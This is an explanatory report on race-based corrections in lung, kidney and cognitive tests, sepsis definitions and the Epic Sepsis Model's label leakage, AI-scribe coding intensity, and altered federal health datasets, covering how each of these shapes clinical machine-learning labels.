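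John Hutchinson developed the spirometer in London in the mid-nineteenth century and used it to chart how lung capacity rises with height. *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* describes how Samuel Cartwright, a plantation physician in the American South, then used it to compare enslaved Black people with free White people. Cartwright reported that Black people had about 20% less lung capacity and took this as evidence that they were biologically suited to slavery. He was building on an older idea that Black people's lungs were different. *Promoting Anti-Racism in Clinical Practice* recounts that Thomas Jefferson had already written of a "difference of structure in the pulmonary apparatus".

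Lundy Braun's *Breathing Race into the Machine* (2014) is the fullest history of the idea that Black people have lower lung capacity than white people. Braun, a professor of medical science and Africana studies at Brown University, traces the idea from the plantations to a large study at the end of the Civil War. The study appeared to confirm the difference, and others used it to argue that Black people were unfit for freedom. Later researchers kept finding a gap and attributing it to innate biology. They gave much less attention to polluted air, poor nutrition and hard labour, any of which can stunt or damage lungs.

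Eventually manufacturers built the assumption into the machine. *Race Rather than Environment in the Spirometer*, a review of Braun's book, describes a photograph of a spirometer with two switches, labelled "race" and "sex". Setting the race switch to Black lowered the expected volume by 10 to 15%. In older practice, laboratories multiplied the expected volume by 0.88 for Black patients and 0.94 for Asian patients, according to *Research race-specific reference values and lung function impairment, breathlessness and prognosis*. In 2012 the Global Lung Function Initiative, an international group of researchers, replaced the fixed factors with curves fitted separately to each racial group, but the expected values for African Americans stayed 10 to 15% lower.

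Anyone operating the device could thus change a diagnosis by changing an entry in the patient's record. In Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Researchers tried to fix a racist lung test*, Aaron Baugh, a lung specialist at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), describes a worker who came for a disability assessment. The machine listed him as Black and rated his lungs normal, though he had severe symptoms. When he mentioned that one of his parents was White, staff changed the entry, and the same breaths then indicated significant disability. The entry may not come from the patient. In the hospital data used in *Adopting Global Lung Function Initiative Reference Equations Alters Pulmonary Function Testing Interpretation*, either the patient reported their race or the technician guessed it.

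### Money, jobs and brain injury

The adjustment affects compensation as well as treatment. In 1999 the *Baltimore Sun* reported that Owens Corning, an insulation manufacturer facing claims from workers exposed to asbestos, wanted stricter standards for Black claimants. Braun's *Twisting Lung Function Measurements Based on Race* presents this as an attempt to limit disability claims with race-corrected measurements. In a 2013 interview with Brown University, Braun said that the company's lawyers had asked for race correction before workers' cases could move forward. A Black worker would have needed more lung damage than a White colleague for a case to proceed.

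A hypothetical veteran is expected, based on his age, sex and height, to exhale 4.0 litres in the first second. He exhales 2.6 litres, which is 65% of the expected value. The old race adjustment multiplies the expected value by 0.88, which lowers it to 3.52 litres and raises his result to 74%. The US Department of Veterans Affairs rates lung disability partly by this percentage, with a 30% disability rating for results between 56% and 70% and a 10% rating for results between 71% and 80%. The difference between the two ratings is worth about $4,110 a year at 2023 rates. If he applied to be a firefighter, though, the adjustment would help him, because a result below 70% disqualifies applicants.

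Race adjustment also affected cognitive testing of retired American football players. Under the National Football League's concussion settlement, which a federal court approved in 2015, they could claim money if tests showed dementia. Examiners compared each player's raw score with norms, the scores expected of healthy people with a similar background. The norms they commonly used included race and set lower expected scores for Black people. For example, if the expected score were 50 for White men and 44 for Black men, and impairment meant scoring at least 15 points below that, a White player would qualify at 35 or lower and a Black player at 29 or lower. A score of 32 would then qualify only the White player for compensation.

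Neuropsychologists had developed these norms partly to avoid diagnosing dementia in healthy Black people, whose test scores reflect unequal schooling among other things. This can protect patients in a clinic, but using the norms in a compensation scheme meant assuming that a Black player had started with less ability and so had lost less. Two Black former players, Kevin Henry and Najeh Davenport, sued in 2020. The league agreed in 2021 to stop using race norms, and in 2022 the judge approved a revised scheme under which players could have earlier tests rescored.

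### Who gains and loses when lung equations drop race

In 2022 the Global Lung Function Initiative published equations that do not use race. They are in effect a weighted average across racial groups, so expected lung volume rises for Black people and falls for White people. The American Thoracic Society, the main US professional body for lung medicine, recommended race-neutral interpretation in 2023.

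Researchers projected the effects of a complete switch from the 2012 to the 2022 equations by applying both to data on 369,077 people and scaling the results up to the 249 million Americans aged 6 to 79 who can perform the test well. About 12.5 million people would gain or lose a finding of impaired breathing, 2.05 million would move to a different grade of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), and 413,000 veterans would receive a different disability payment. The table gives the net changes for the two groups most affected.

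| Outcome under race-neutral equations | Black Americans | White Americans |
|---|---|---|
| Low lung volume without airway obstruction | 2.34 million more | 5.37 million fewer |
| Moderate to severe COPD | 428,000 more | 1.10 million fewer |
| Moderate to severe impairment rating, for workers exposed to dust or fumes | 638,000 more | 938,000 fewer |
| Disqualified from firefighting | 754,000 more | 1.27 million fewer |
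| Yearly veterans' disability payments | $1.10 billion more | $0.52 billion less |

Changes for Hispanic Americans would mostly go in the same direction as for White Americans. Among veterans, about 216,000 Black recipients would gain, most of them between $1,991 and $4,110 a year, while 150,000 White recipients would lose similar amounts. The firefighting figures overstate the practical effect because they count every working-age adult with the relevant exposure, most of whom will never apply.

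The race-adjusted and race-neutral equations predicted symptoms, hospital stays, new disease and death almost equally well. Their C statistics differed by about one percentage point at most. The C statistic is the chance that a randomly chosen person who had the outcome had a worse lung result than a randomly chosen person who did not. It averages over every possible cut-off, but a diagnosis or a payment depends on a single one. At the usual cut-off for abnormal results, for most of these outcomes, the race-neutral equations flagged more of the Black patients who went on to have the outcome and more of those who did not. They flagged fewer White and Hispanic patients in both groups.

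Test results that make a patient look sicker can also keep that patient from getting treatment. In one study, surgeons were less likely to recommend removing a lung cancer from a Black patient when they saw race-neutral results. Not operating could deny a patient a cure, or spare someone with weak lungs a dangerous operation.

### Giving back waiting time for kidneys

The kidney correction changed the equation and was also meant to repair past harm. From 27 July 2022, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, which sets the rules for US transplant lists, barred hospitals from using race in kidney estimates. In December 2022, its board voted unanimously to make hospitals search their lists for Black candidates whom the old equations had delayed, as HRSA's *Waiting time modifications for candidates affected by race-inclusive eGFR calculations* explains. The policy took effect on 5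 January 2023. To qualify under OPTN (2025), a candidate must be registered as Black or African American and have a documented estimate above 20 that a race-neutral equation would have put at 20 or below. The man in the worked example would qualify if his old blood test could be found.

By June 2025 more than 21,000 Black candidates had received credit, with a median gain of 1.7 years, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026). The average wait for a kidney is three to five years. Of those credited, 7,484 received a transplant during the study period, January 2022 to June 2025. The transplant rate for Black candidates rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings right after the change and then levelled off. The rate for other candidates did not change significantly, and White candidates still had the highest rate.

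The study compared rates before and after a national policy, so other changes in transplantation at the time could account for some of the rise. Transplants also increased overall during the period, which partly explains why other groups had no measurable loss. If the supply of kidneys were fixed, moving one person up the list would move others down.

Fewer than a third of Black candidates received any credit. Some were not diagnosed until their kidneys failed, so they had no earlier test to reinterpret. For others, the problem was missing records. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* followed 274 eligible Black patients at one transplant centre and found that only 109 received credit. The centre lacked the necessary laboratory results for 104, while 26 had left the list, 26 already had a transplant, and nine had died. Those credited gained 2.7 years on average,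 and one gained 21 years. Patients who had moved between health systems, or whose hospital had few staff to search old files, probably had the worst chance of proving the delay.

The waiting-time credit also reaches only people already on the list. Garimella, a kidney specialist interviewed in ConsultantLive's *OPTN Policy Gave Back Time to Waitlisted Black Kidney Candidates*, said the remaining challenge is getting onto the list, and not only for Black patients. In August 2026, 27,487 Black patients were waiting for a kidney, according to Brevard (2026), *Kidney disease disproportionately affects Black Americans. Organ donation can help change that*.

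### Arguments for and against adjustment

The best case for adjustment is that it corrects a real error. Creatinine depends on more than kidney function, and the developers of the kidney equations found higher average levels in Black participants. The argument is that without a correction, doctors will think some healthy kidneys are failing. Vyas, Eisenstein and Jones (2020) report in *Hidden in Plain Sight* that defenders of the adjustment acknowledged race as a social category but warned that dropping the adjustment might lead to overdiagnosis and overtreatment of Black patients. A person with a false diagnosis may get needless tests and drugs, or lose a job.

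*Examining discordance in spirometry reference equations* makes a similar case for lungs. It counts a finding of restricted breathing as false when the race-specific equation disagrees. By that standard, leaving race out of the equation gave a false finding to 26% of the Black participants without restricted breathing, and 90% of the Black participants it flagged were flagged wrongly. This assumes that the race-specific equation is right, which is the point in dispute.

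Better evidence comes from following patients over time, as *Lung Function Trajectory Using Race-Specific vs Race-Neutral Global Lung Function Initiative Coefficients* did at a single centre. Black patients whose results changed from normal to abnormal under the race-neutral equations had lung function that changed over time much like that of Black patients whose results were abnormal under both sets of equations. White patients whose results changed from abnormal to normal resembled those whose results were normal under both. This suggests that the new labels were right for these patients. They had all come to a hospital for testing, so the finding may not apply to healthy people applying for jobs.

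Vyas and colleagues compiled race-adjusted tools from across medicine and criticized how they were developed as well as their accuracy. Developers had usually run a regression on patient data, seen that race correlated with the outcome, and kept it in the formula, often without knowing why it mattered. A heart failure score from the American Heart Association added three points for patients who were not Black, with no rationale given, which made Black patients appear to be at lower risk. A score for kidney stones did the same, and a later attempt to validate it found that race did not predict stones. For kidney function, the usual explanation was that Black people are more muscular, but later analyses cast doubt on this.

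Developers also chose which correlations to keep. In the study behind a calculator for vaginal birth after a caesarean, marital status and insurance type predicted success, as did race and ethnicity. The developers left out marital status and insurance but kept race and ethnicity, which lowered the estimate for Black and Hispanic women. Since doctors use the calculator to advise on whether to attempt labour, a lower estimate could steer more of these women towards surgery.

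Race is a crude category for adjusting measurements. Vyas and colleagues ask whether a doctor should adjust the kidney estimate of a patient with a White mother and a Black father, and note that the guidelines don't cover this case. They propose that doctors ask of any race adjustment whether the evidence for it is robust, whether a plausible causal mechanism explains the difference, and whether using it would relieve or worsen health inequities.

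The third test is hard to apply to lungs, because the same change that raises a Black veteran's pension can bar a Black applicant from the fire service. Vyas and colleagues favour practices that may reduce inequity while the cause of a difference is uncertain. That works well for the transplant list, where an earlier start can only help the patient, but less well for decisions about surgery. Some of the difficulty comes from using one percentage for many purposes. A fire service could test whether applicants can do the work, and a surgeon needs to know how much lung a patient can safely lose. Neither question is about how the person compares with an average person of any race. Hughes (2024), in *Ethnicity corrections in pulmonary function test reports*, proposes a more modest solution, noting the patient's ethnic origin on the report and leaving the numbers uncorrected.

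### How adjusted values reach machine learning

A developer can leave race out of a model's inputs and still include it through a measurement. Suppose a model trained on older records uses age, sex, creatinine and the reported kidney estimate. For the man of 50, the equation without its race term gives 18.0. If his record shows 20.8, the ratio is 1.159, which means he was recorded as Black. A flexible model could learn to use that difference even if no one intended it to.

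Adjusted values cause a different problem when used as labels. If developers train a model to predict which patients will reach an estimate of 20, the older records count the man as a case if he is White and as a non-case if he is Black, on the same blood test. The model learns to predict advanced kidney disease later in Black patients than it actually occurs. A model that predicts COPD grades or "normal" lung results has the same flaw wherever the laboratory used race-specific equations. Ghassemi and Nsoesie (2022), in *In medicine, how do we machine learn anything real?*, argue more generally that if a clinical score misjudges severity in Black patients, a model trained to predict that score automates the misjudgement. They do not measure how much harm adjusted values have done in any working model.

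They also recount the experience of Patricia Williams, a legal scholar whom a hospital had labelled as Black. A program for decisions about bone loss would not generate recommendations for her. Once she changed the label to White, it prompted her for her family history and past fractures.

When a hospital changes equations, its older and newer estimates are not directly comparable. The same Black patient with the same creatinine level has a kidney function estimate of 20.8 in a record from 2019 and 19.1 in one from 2024, so a model trained across both periods could treat the change in formula as a decline in health. Developers can correct this fairly easily for kidneys, because the record normally keeps the creatinine level and they can recompute every estimate with one equation. They can do the same for lungs if the laboratory stored the measured volumes in litres, but not if only the percentage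 or the diagnosis was kept. They would also have to know which equation the laboratory used and when it switched.

Vyas and colleagues' objection to unexplained correlations applies more strongly to machine learning than to the equations they reviewed. The designers of a heart failure score had to write down three points for race, so a critic could find them. In a model with hundreds of inputs, the same correlation may be spread over many of them, leaving no single term to remove.

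### US policy in late 2026

American institutions have been removing race from clinical tools one at a time. KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026), a health policy brief, describes a growing number of specialties and institutions making this change. Hospitals must follow the transplant network's ban, but changes to lung equations depend on professional guidance and on each laboratory's decision to reprogram its machines, which UCSF and the Mass General Brigham hospitals in Boston have done. Mass General Brigham's *Efforts Underway to End Race-Based Lung Function Assessments* reports that researchers there and elsewhere want a remedy for workers whose past disability ratings were too low, as kidney patients have had.

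Clinicians, vendors, specialty societies and payers share responsibility for these tools, and the California Health Care Foundation blames this division for keeping harmful ones in use. Lawsuits over kidney transplants show the same division. One accuses the United Network for Organ Sharing, the non-profit that long ran the transplant system, of prolonging Black patients' waits by encouraging hospitals to use the flawed adjustment. The network replied that its policy was "silent" on how hospitals calculated the scores (Law360, *Organ Network Says Kidney Race Bias Claims Can't Proceed*). In February 2026 a federal judge in Georgia let a Black veteran's similar suit go ahead (Caulder, 2026, *Organ Donor Network Must Face Veteran's Waitlist Bias Suit*). That month another federal judge was weighing whether a case against the network and Cedars-Sinai, a Los Angeles hospital, could proceed as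 a class action (Daily Journal, 2026, *Judge weighs class status in race-based kidney scoring suit*).

In July 2026 the Department of Health and Human Services issued a civil rights rule and announced that it would no longer "sort people by race", as Lucas (2026) reports in *HHS Restores Individual-Based Civil Rights*. Taken literally, that would count against race terms in medical equations, but it could equally count against the waiting-time credit, which only candidates registered as Black can receive. America First Legal, a conservative group, has already sued for records of the previous administration's transplant reforms, which the group describes as a plan to allocate organs by race, according to the Washington Examiner's *HHS faces transparency lawsuit over race-focused organ transplant reforms under Biden*. Hospitals still have to assess new Black candidates for the credit, which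 requires the same record of race that the old equation used to the disadvantage of Black patients.

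## Quality targets, billing codes and government datasets

Hospitals record much of what they do because someone requires it or pays for it. Medicare grades them on how they treat certain illnesses, insurers pay according to diagnosis codes, and federal agencies collect the national data that researchers rely on. Developers usually choose their labels from what these bodies make hospitals record. A payer or an agency can therefore shape a model it had no part in building, and changes to its rules also change the label.

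### Three definitions of sepsis

No single test shows whether a patient has sepsis, and clinicians often disagree about the diagnosis, especially when symptoms are vague. Researchers and officials have written definitions that people or software can apply to a patient's record. American hospitals commonly encounter three of these definitions.

| Definition | Main use | What the record must show | Cases in the same 198,494 visits |
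|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Clinical research and training models | A culture of blood or another body fluid, antibiotics, and a rise of at least 2 points on an organ failure score | 5,832 |
| SEP-1 | Grading hospitals | At least two signs of inflammation, such as fever or a fast pulse, plus a failing organ | 2,366 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health statistics from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) | A culture, several days of antibiotics, and a failing organ | 3,881 |

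The counts come from *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026), which applied all three definitions to adult visits at the Mass General Brigham hospitals in 2024. The paper used a version of SEP-1 that software can calculate, which differs in places from the official measure. A hospital that switched from SEP-1 to Sepsis-3 would report more than twice as many cases, even if its patients were no sicker.

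The researchers also tested a single model against all three definitions. Its C statistic (AUROC) was 0.94 for SEP-1, 0.89 for Sepsis-3 and 0.85 for the CDC definition. The order was different for positive predictive value. At the best-balanced threshold for Sepsis-3, 11.4% of flagged visits were true cases, and the comparable figures were 6.8% for SEP-1 and 5.9% for the CDC definition. SEP-1 counts fewer patients as septic, so more of the alerts are false even though the model ranks patients well. A vendor could truthfully advertise the 0.94 for SEP-1 to a hospital where about 14 in 15 of the alerts nurses receive would be false.

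These definitions set a time of onset for each patient, which may be later than when a clinician would act. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, Weissman, Hubbard and colleagues (2025) gave 153 clinicians at three medical centres written summaries based on eight real cases and asked when they would start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time 7.0 hours before the patient met Sepsis-3. A model trained to predict Sepsis-3 onset could therefore prompt treatment too late. Dutta and colleagues' model typically warned 3.4 hours before onset, later than those clinicians would have started treatment. The comparison is rough, because the patients were different and a written summary may make sepsis look more obvious than it does on a busy ward.

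### A treatment checklist tied to payment

SEP-1, which the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) introduced in 2015, is also a checklist. Within three hours of recognising severe sepsis, staff must measure lactate (a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen), take blood cultures and give broad-spectrum antibiotics. Some patients must also receive a large volume of fluid. Within six hours, staff must repeat the lactate test if the first result was high, and for patients in shock they must start drugs that raise blood pressure and document a further examination. A hospital gets no credit for a patient if staff miss any step (Healio's *Q&A*, 2023).

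For years hospitals only had to report their SEP-1 compliance. CMS has since added the measure to a programme that withholds 2% of each participating hospital's base Medicare payments and redistributes the money by quality score. Quality Reporting Center's *Fiscal Year 2026 Hospital Value-Based Purchasing Program Quick Reference Guide* (2023) sets out the first year, which covers patients discharged from October 2025. Hospitals were scored on care given in 2024, against an achievement threshold of 59.7% compliance and a benchmark of 84.4%.

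The direct financial stake is small. Sepsis is one of six measures in a safety category that makes up a quarter of the score. A hospital with $100 million in base payments puts $2 million into the pool. If the six measures count equally, about $83,000 of that depends on SEP-1. Hospitals may care as much about the public website that has shown their compliance rates since 2018.

The evidence that the SEP-1 checklist saves lives is weak. *The Effect of Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock Management Bundle (SEP-1) Compliance*, a 2025 review by Ford, Morrison and colleagues, covers 17 studies, none of them a randomised trial. Twelve compared patients who received the full checklist with those who did not. Five of these found fewer deaths in at least one group of patients, and seven found no difference. The other five compared death rates before and after hospitals adopted SEP-1, and only one found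 an improvement, at a hospital that had started a wider sepsis programme at the same time. In the largest before-and-after study, which covered 117,510 patients at 114 hospitals, 20.3% died before SEP-1 and 20.4% after it. Ford and colleagues judged none of the 17 studies to be at low risk of bias.

The best study in favour of SEP-1 matched Medicare patients who received the full checklist with similar patients who did not, and found that the death rate was 5.7 percentage points lower in those who received it. But the patients whose care missed a step were much more likely to be in septic shock. Among patients in shock, the death rates were similar, at 38% with the six-hour checklist and 35% without it.

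In *Complex Sepsis Presentations, SEP-1 Compliance, and Outcomes*, Rhee, Train and colleagues (2025) reviewed the charts of 590 septic patients at four academic hospitals to learn why staff miss required steps. The 255 patients whose care did not comply with SEP-1 were harder to diagnose and treat. More than half had no fever, compared with 36% of the others. They were also more likely to have another acute illness or to need an urgent bedside procedure.

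Of the patients who received compliant care, 11.9% died, against 16.1% of the rest, an odds ratio of 0.60 (below 1 favours the checklist). The ratio rose to 0.71 when the researchers adjusted for age and other illnesses, to 0.86 when they also adjusted for severity, and to 1.08 when they added the complications they had found in the charts. The uncertainty range for the last figure is 0.61 to 1.91, so the study can't rule out benefit or harm. It does suggest that a hospital's compliance score partly measures how straightforward its patients are. A model trained to predict "good sepsis care" from this measure would also partly learn to predict which patients are straightforward.

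Six professional societies, including the Infectious Diseases Society of America, asked CMS in 2023 to retire SEP-1 and judge hospitals by outcomes. They worry about unnecessary antibiotics, which breed resistant bacteria. Sepsis Alliance (2025), a patient organisation, wants CMS to keep SEP-1 alongside new outcome measures, because it is the only national standard for what happens in the first hours. It argues for accountability on the grounds that "you can't manage what you don't measure." That argument has force for patients if staff have overlooked their sepsis in the past, though SEP-1 can't include patients whose sepsis nobody identified.

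CMS has kept the checklist, and Quality Reporting Center's *SEP-1 Webinar* (2026) introduced hospital staff to another revision of it in May. CMS has also decided to penalise hospitals for readmissions after sepsis from fiscal year 2030, according to its *FY 2027 Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System* (2026). Outcome measures will not settle the argument over definitions. A proposed national measure of sepsis deaths builds on the CDC definition, and a hospital that identifies more mild cases will report a lower death rate even if the same number of people die.

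### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems, a large vendor of hospital record software, released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The first version gave each patient a score from 0 to 100, updated every 15 or 20 minutes. The results of early outside tests depended on what counted as sepsis and when.

In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan published a validation of the Epic Sepsis Model on their own hospital's patients. According to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the model had a C statistic of 0.63, well below Epic's own figure. It sent alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients and still missed two-thirds of those with sepsis. One of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but the two sides disagreed about the label. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool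 less accurate than claimed* reports that Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes alone, a definition the researchers thought imprecise and of little clinical meaning.

A second Michigan team then asked how much of the model's accuracy came from the clinicians. A physician who suspects sepsis orders a blood culture and antibiotics. Those orders enter the record, which supplies the model's inputs, and the score rises. Some hours later the patient meets the formal definition of sepsis, and an evaluator counts the high score as a correct early prediction. Researchers call this label leakage because information about the answer has leaked into the inputs.

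In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested a model on 77,582 hospital stays, of which 3,766 involved sepsis. In 85% of the septic stays, clinicians had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the definition of sepsis. The researchers calculated the model's C statistic, for which 0.5 is no better than chance, three times, each time discarding more of its later predictions.

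| Predictions counted | C statistic | Positive predictive value | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Only those before the patient met the definition | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Only those before the first sign of treatment | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

When the researchers looked at each kind of order separately, the model's accuracy fell furthest for predictions made before a blood culture, when a clinician most needed help. A culture is a fairly direct record of a physician's suspicion. *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, in Becker's Hospital Review, quotes Jenna Wiens, the senior researcher, as saying that the data probably "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion that the patient has sepsis."

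Suppose the invented ward's tool, which caught 45 of 50 septic patients at its loosest threshold, had the same flaw. If physicians had ordered antibiotics for 27 of the 45 before the alert arrived, only 18 alerts would have given staff new information. The ward would still report 90% sensitivity, and managers could credit the software with judgements that nurses and physicians had already made.

Epic replied that other organisations had studied the same model in live use and published positive results. One of them reported that the odds of dying in hospital with sepsis fell by 44% after it introduced an alert based on the model. Dutta and colleagues regard that study as prone to bias because it identified patients by billing code. Staff who are watching for sepsis tend to record more mild cases, which lowers the death rate among recorded cases even if no more patients survive.

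Epic released a second version in 2022, trained on Sepsis-3 instead of billing codes. Each hospital retrains it on its own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 visits at four health systems. It outperformed the old version at all four, with C statistics from 0.82 to 0.92. When they counted only predictions made before clinicians had ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, the range fell slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. Dutta and colleagues also found little or no loss when they discarded predictions made after antibiotics or blood cultures. Discarding those made after the first lactate test, however, lowered the C statistic for Sepsis-3 from 0.89 to 0.75.

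Epic appears to have fixed most of the leakage, but staff still face many false alerts. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. If no alerts were silenced, staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 of them to find one patient who developed sepsis within 12 hours. Wong and colleagues suggest silencing repeat alerts, which would reduce the number without making any single alert more accurate. They also rate the model below some rivals, including Duke's Sepsis Watch. By August 2025, about 95 health care organisations with a total of 731 hospitals were using the new version, while more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

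The threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases was a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory in Atlanta. A hospital that copied another's setting could miss many cases or send its nurses too many alerts. The model also can't give reliable scores in the first hour without a blood count. At Michigan, 30% of patients with sepsis met the definition within that hour and had no blood count yet, so the researchers had to leave them out.

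Even the improved model depends on clinicians' actions, because Sepsis-3 counts a patient only if somebody took a culture and gave antibiotics. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis excludes septic patients who were never treated, like the 10 undiagnosed patients on the invented ward. SEP-1 also gives hospitals a reason to order tests and antibiotics early, and Ford and colleagues report that lactate testing and broad-spectrum antibiotic use rose after its introduction. A rule written to improve treatment can therefore change which patients a research definition counts as septic, and so what later models learn.

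### Payment by diagnosis code

Billing affects many more records than sepsis reporting does. Medicare pays a hospital a single sum for each inpatient stay, based on the diagnosis, the treatment and the severity of the illness. The hospital reports these as codes that it assigns at discharge. Suppose, with invented prices, that Medicare pays $8,000 for a pneumonia stay and $12,000 for the same stay with a serious complication. If a physician treats the complication but leaves it out of the note, the hospital loses $4,000. Hospitals therefore have good reason to search notes for missing diagnoses and, apart from the risk of a fraud case, much less reason to search for extra ones.

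Office visits are billed similarly, on a scale of codes that pays more for more complex visits. "Coding intensity" is how many diagnoses providers record and how severe or complex they make each case look. It can rise because patients are sicker, because notes are more complete, or because of upcoding, which means billing for more than the care or the illness justifies.

Software has recently made fuller notes easier to produce. An AI scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note, and related tools suggest the billing codes. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, cites an American Medical Association survey in which the share of clinicians using AI for notes or coding rose from 21% in 2024 to 28% in 2026. In one study GAO describes, scribes cut the time clinicians spent on notes by 20%, or two minutes per appointment. Vendors also advertise that scribes raise income. Axios reports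 a case study in which one scribe, Suki, brought in up to $1,000 more a month per provider.

Insurers and hospitals now dispute what the extra codes mean. In a working group convened by the Peterson institute, both sides agreed that coding intensity had risen, particularly in 2025, as scribes spread. Blue Health Intelligence, the data company of the Blue Cross Blue Shield insurers, estimated that more aggressive coding with AI had added about $2.3 billion to health spending. According to TechTarget's *How AI scribes are shifting coding intensity, reimbursement*, about $663 million of that was for hospital stays and at least $1.67 billion was for outpatient care. *Coding intensity is climbing where AI documentation landed*, from the trade website HCC Buddy, reports that the inpatient analysis covered about 62 million members from April 2022 to March 2025 and found the growth in complex cases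 concentrated in 10% of hospitals.

Insurers point to anaemia after childbirth, which hospitals recorded in women who had not needed a blood transfusion. HFMA, the association of hospital finance managers, published a reply that many such patients need only iron tablets or monitoring, and that the diagnosis is valid without a transfusion. Both points can be true, because the women may well have had mild anaemia that hospitals used to leave out of the record. In that case, the insurer is paying more for the same patients and the same care.

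Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing* examined claims from 2018 to 2024 at six health systems that had publicly announced their use of AI scribes. Visits shifted towards higher-paying codes at all six, though to differing degrees. Trilliant chose the six because they had adopted the software, and other things also changed in those years, so this does not prove that scribes caused the shift. Allison Oakes, the company's research chief, said in Healthcare Innovation's *What's the Link Between Ambient Scribes and Increased Coding Intensity?* that the increase may reflect more accurate notes rather than deliberate overbilling. She also said that patients would see higher bills without necessarily receiving more or better care.

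The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls the claims "unsubstantiated" and attributes the rise to older patients, changes in the coding system and other causes. The association adds that the law requires hospitals to code correctly. It also accuses insurers of upcoding, citing an estimate by the Medicare Payment Advisory Commission, which advises Congress, that the practice contributed to $40 billion in overpayments to Medicare Advantage plans. Those plans receive more money for members with more recorded diagnoses, so they also have an incentive to add codes.

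An ageing population explains a slow national rise better than it explains a jump concentrated in a tenth of hospitals. But the concentration doesn't show that AI was responsible, or that the codes were wrong. Independent reviewers could provide better evidence by comparing recordings of visits with the codes billed, without knowing which notes the software had written. None of these reports includes such a comparison.

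HCC Buddy reports that since October 2025 Cigna has automatically lowered many claims for complex visits by one level unless the notes clearly support the higher code. Physicians with complicated patients must therefore write more to be paid in full, which makes an AI scribe more attractive. Nurses and other staff also have to check what the scribe writes.

The dispute matters to developers because diagnoses are among the most common labels and inputs. The relabelled care-management score, for example, relied on the number of chronic conditions in patients' records. Suppose two patients each have seven conditions, and a programme admits anyone with six on record. The first patient's clinic uses a scribe and records all seven, while the second patient's clinic has no scribe and its hurried physicians record five. Only the first patient gets the extra nurse, although the label is now based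 on illness instead of cost. If well-funded clinics adopt scribes sooner, the new label could favour their patients much as the cost label did.

After a hospital buys a scribe, its notes list more diagnoses per patient, so a model trained on earlier notes may rate patients as higher risk when their health has not changed. The developers of the first Epic model used billing codes to decide who had sepsis, so the same kind of error can enter the label itself. The hospital's finance department and the scribe's vendor can affect a clinical model without knowing it exists.

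### Changes to federal datasets

Government agencies revise what they collect every year, usually in public. In its July 2026 rule, CMS added three measures to the main hospital reporting programme and dropped three others on preventing and treating blood clots, with all the changes taking effect two or three years later. A hospital or developer that depends on one of these measures has time to object or adjust.

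Early in 2025, agencies changed many health datasets with much less warning. In *Data manipulation within the US Federal Government*, a letter in *The Lancet*, Freilich and Kesselheim (2025) examined datasets that federal health agencies and the Department of Veterans Affairs had modified between 20 January and 25 March, comparing them with older copies in an internet archive. Of 232 datasets, 114 had substantial alterations. In 106 of those, the word "gender" had become "sex". Only 15 of the 114 carried any note of the change.

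The reason was an executive order that President Donald Trump signed on 20 January 2025. It declared that the government would recognise two sexes, told agencies to use the word "sex" in place of "gender", and barred federal forms from asking about gender identity. Officials presented this as a return to biological accuracy. The new heading may well be better for some datasets, because many older forms used "gender" to mean sex and offered a choice of male or female. Other surveys asked people how they identify, so the new heading misdescribes their answers. A researcher who finds an altered file with no note attached cannot tell which kind of question people were asked.

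In Jacobs and Wallach's terms, the agencies changed the construct but kept the same responses. A developer who downloads such a file will train a model on people's reported gender and believe it describes their sex. This matters for tools such as kidney and lung equations that calculate different results for men and women.

Doctors and researchers sued over federal health pages and datasets that agencies had removed or changed under the same order. In February 2025 a federal judge in Washington ordered agencies to restore material that Doctors for America relied on, and in July he ruled that the removals had been unlawful. In September the health department settled a separate case brought by medical groups in Washington State and agreed to restore more pages. Some restored pages carried a notice that the administration rejected their content. The rulings can bring back old files, but they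 don't require an agency to keep a question in its next survey.

### Checking a model for a group nobody records

If a record no longer shows who belongs to a group, nobody can find out from that record whether a model works for them. Overall sensitivity is an average of the sensitivity in each group, weighted by the group's share of the cases:

overall sensitivity = w × (sensitivity in the group) + (1 − w) × (sensitivity in everyone else)

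Suppose 1,000 patients have sepsis, 20 of them belong to the group, and the model catches 800 in total. Its overall sensitivity is 80%, and w is 0.02. If the model catches none of the 20, it catches 800 of the other 980, or 81.6%. If it catches all 20, it catches 780 of the others, or 79.6%. The equation has two unknowns, the model's sensitivity for the group and for everyone else. Solving it requires a column in the record showing who belongs to the group, and more patients or a more sophisticated audit can't make up for a missing column.

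Restoring the column does not always give a clear answer. If the model catches 16 of the 20 cases, its sensitivity in the group is 80%, but with so few cases the true figure could plausibly lie between about 58% and 92%. This is why small groups need national data, and why a change in a federal survey hurts them more than it hurts a large group that any single hospital can study.

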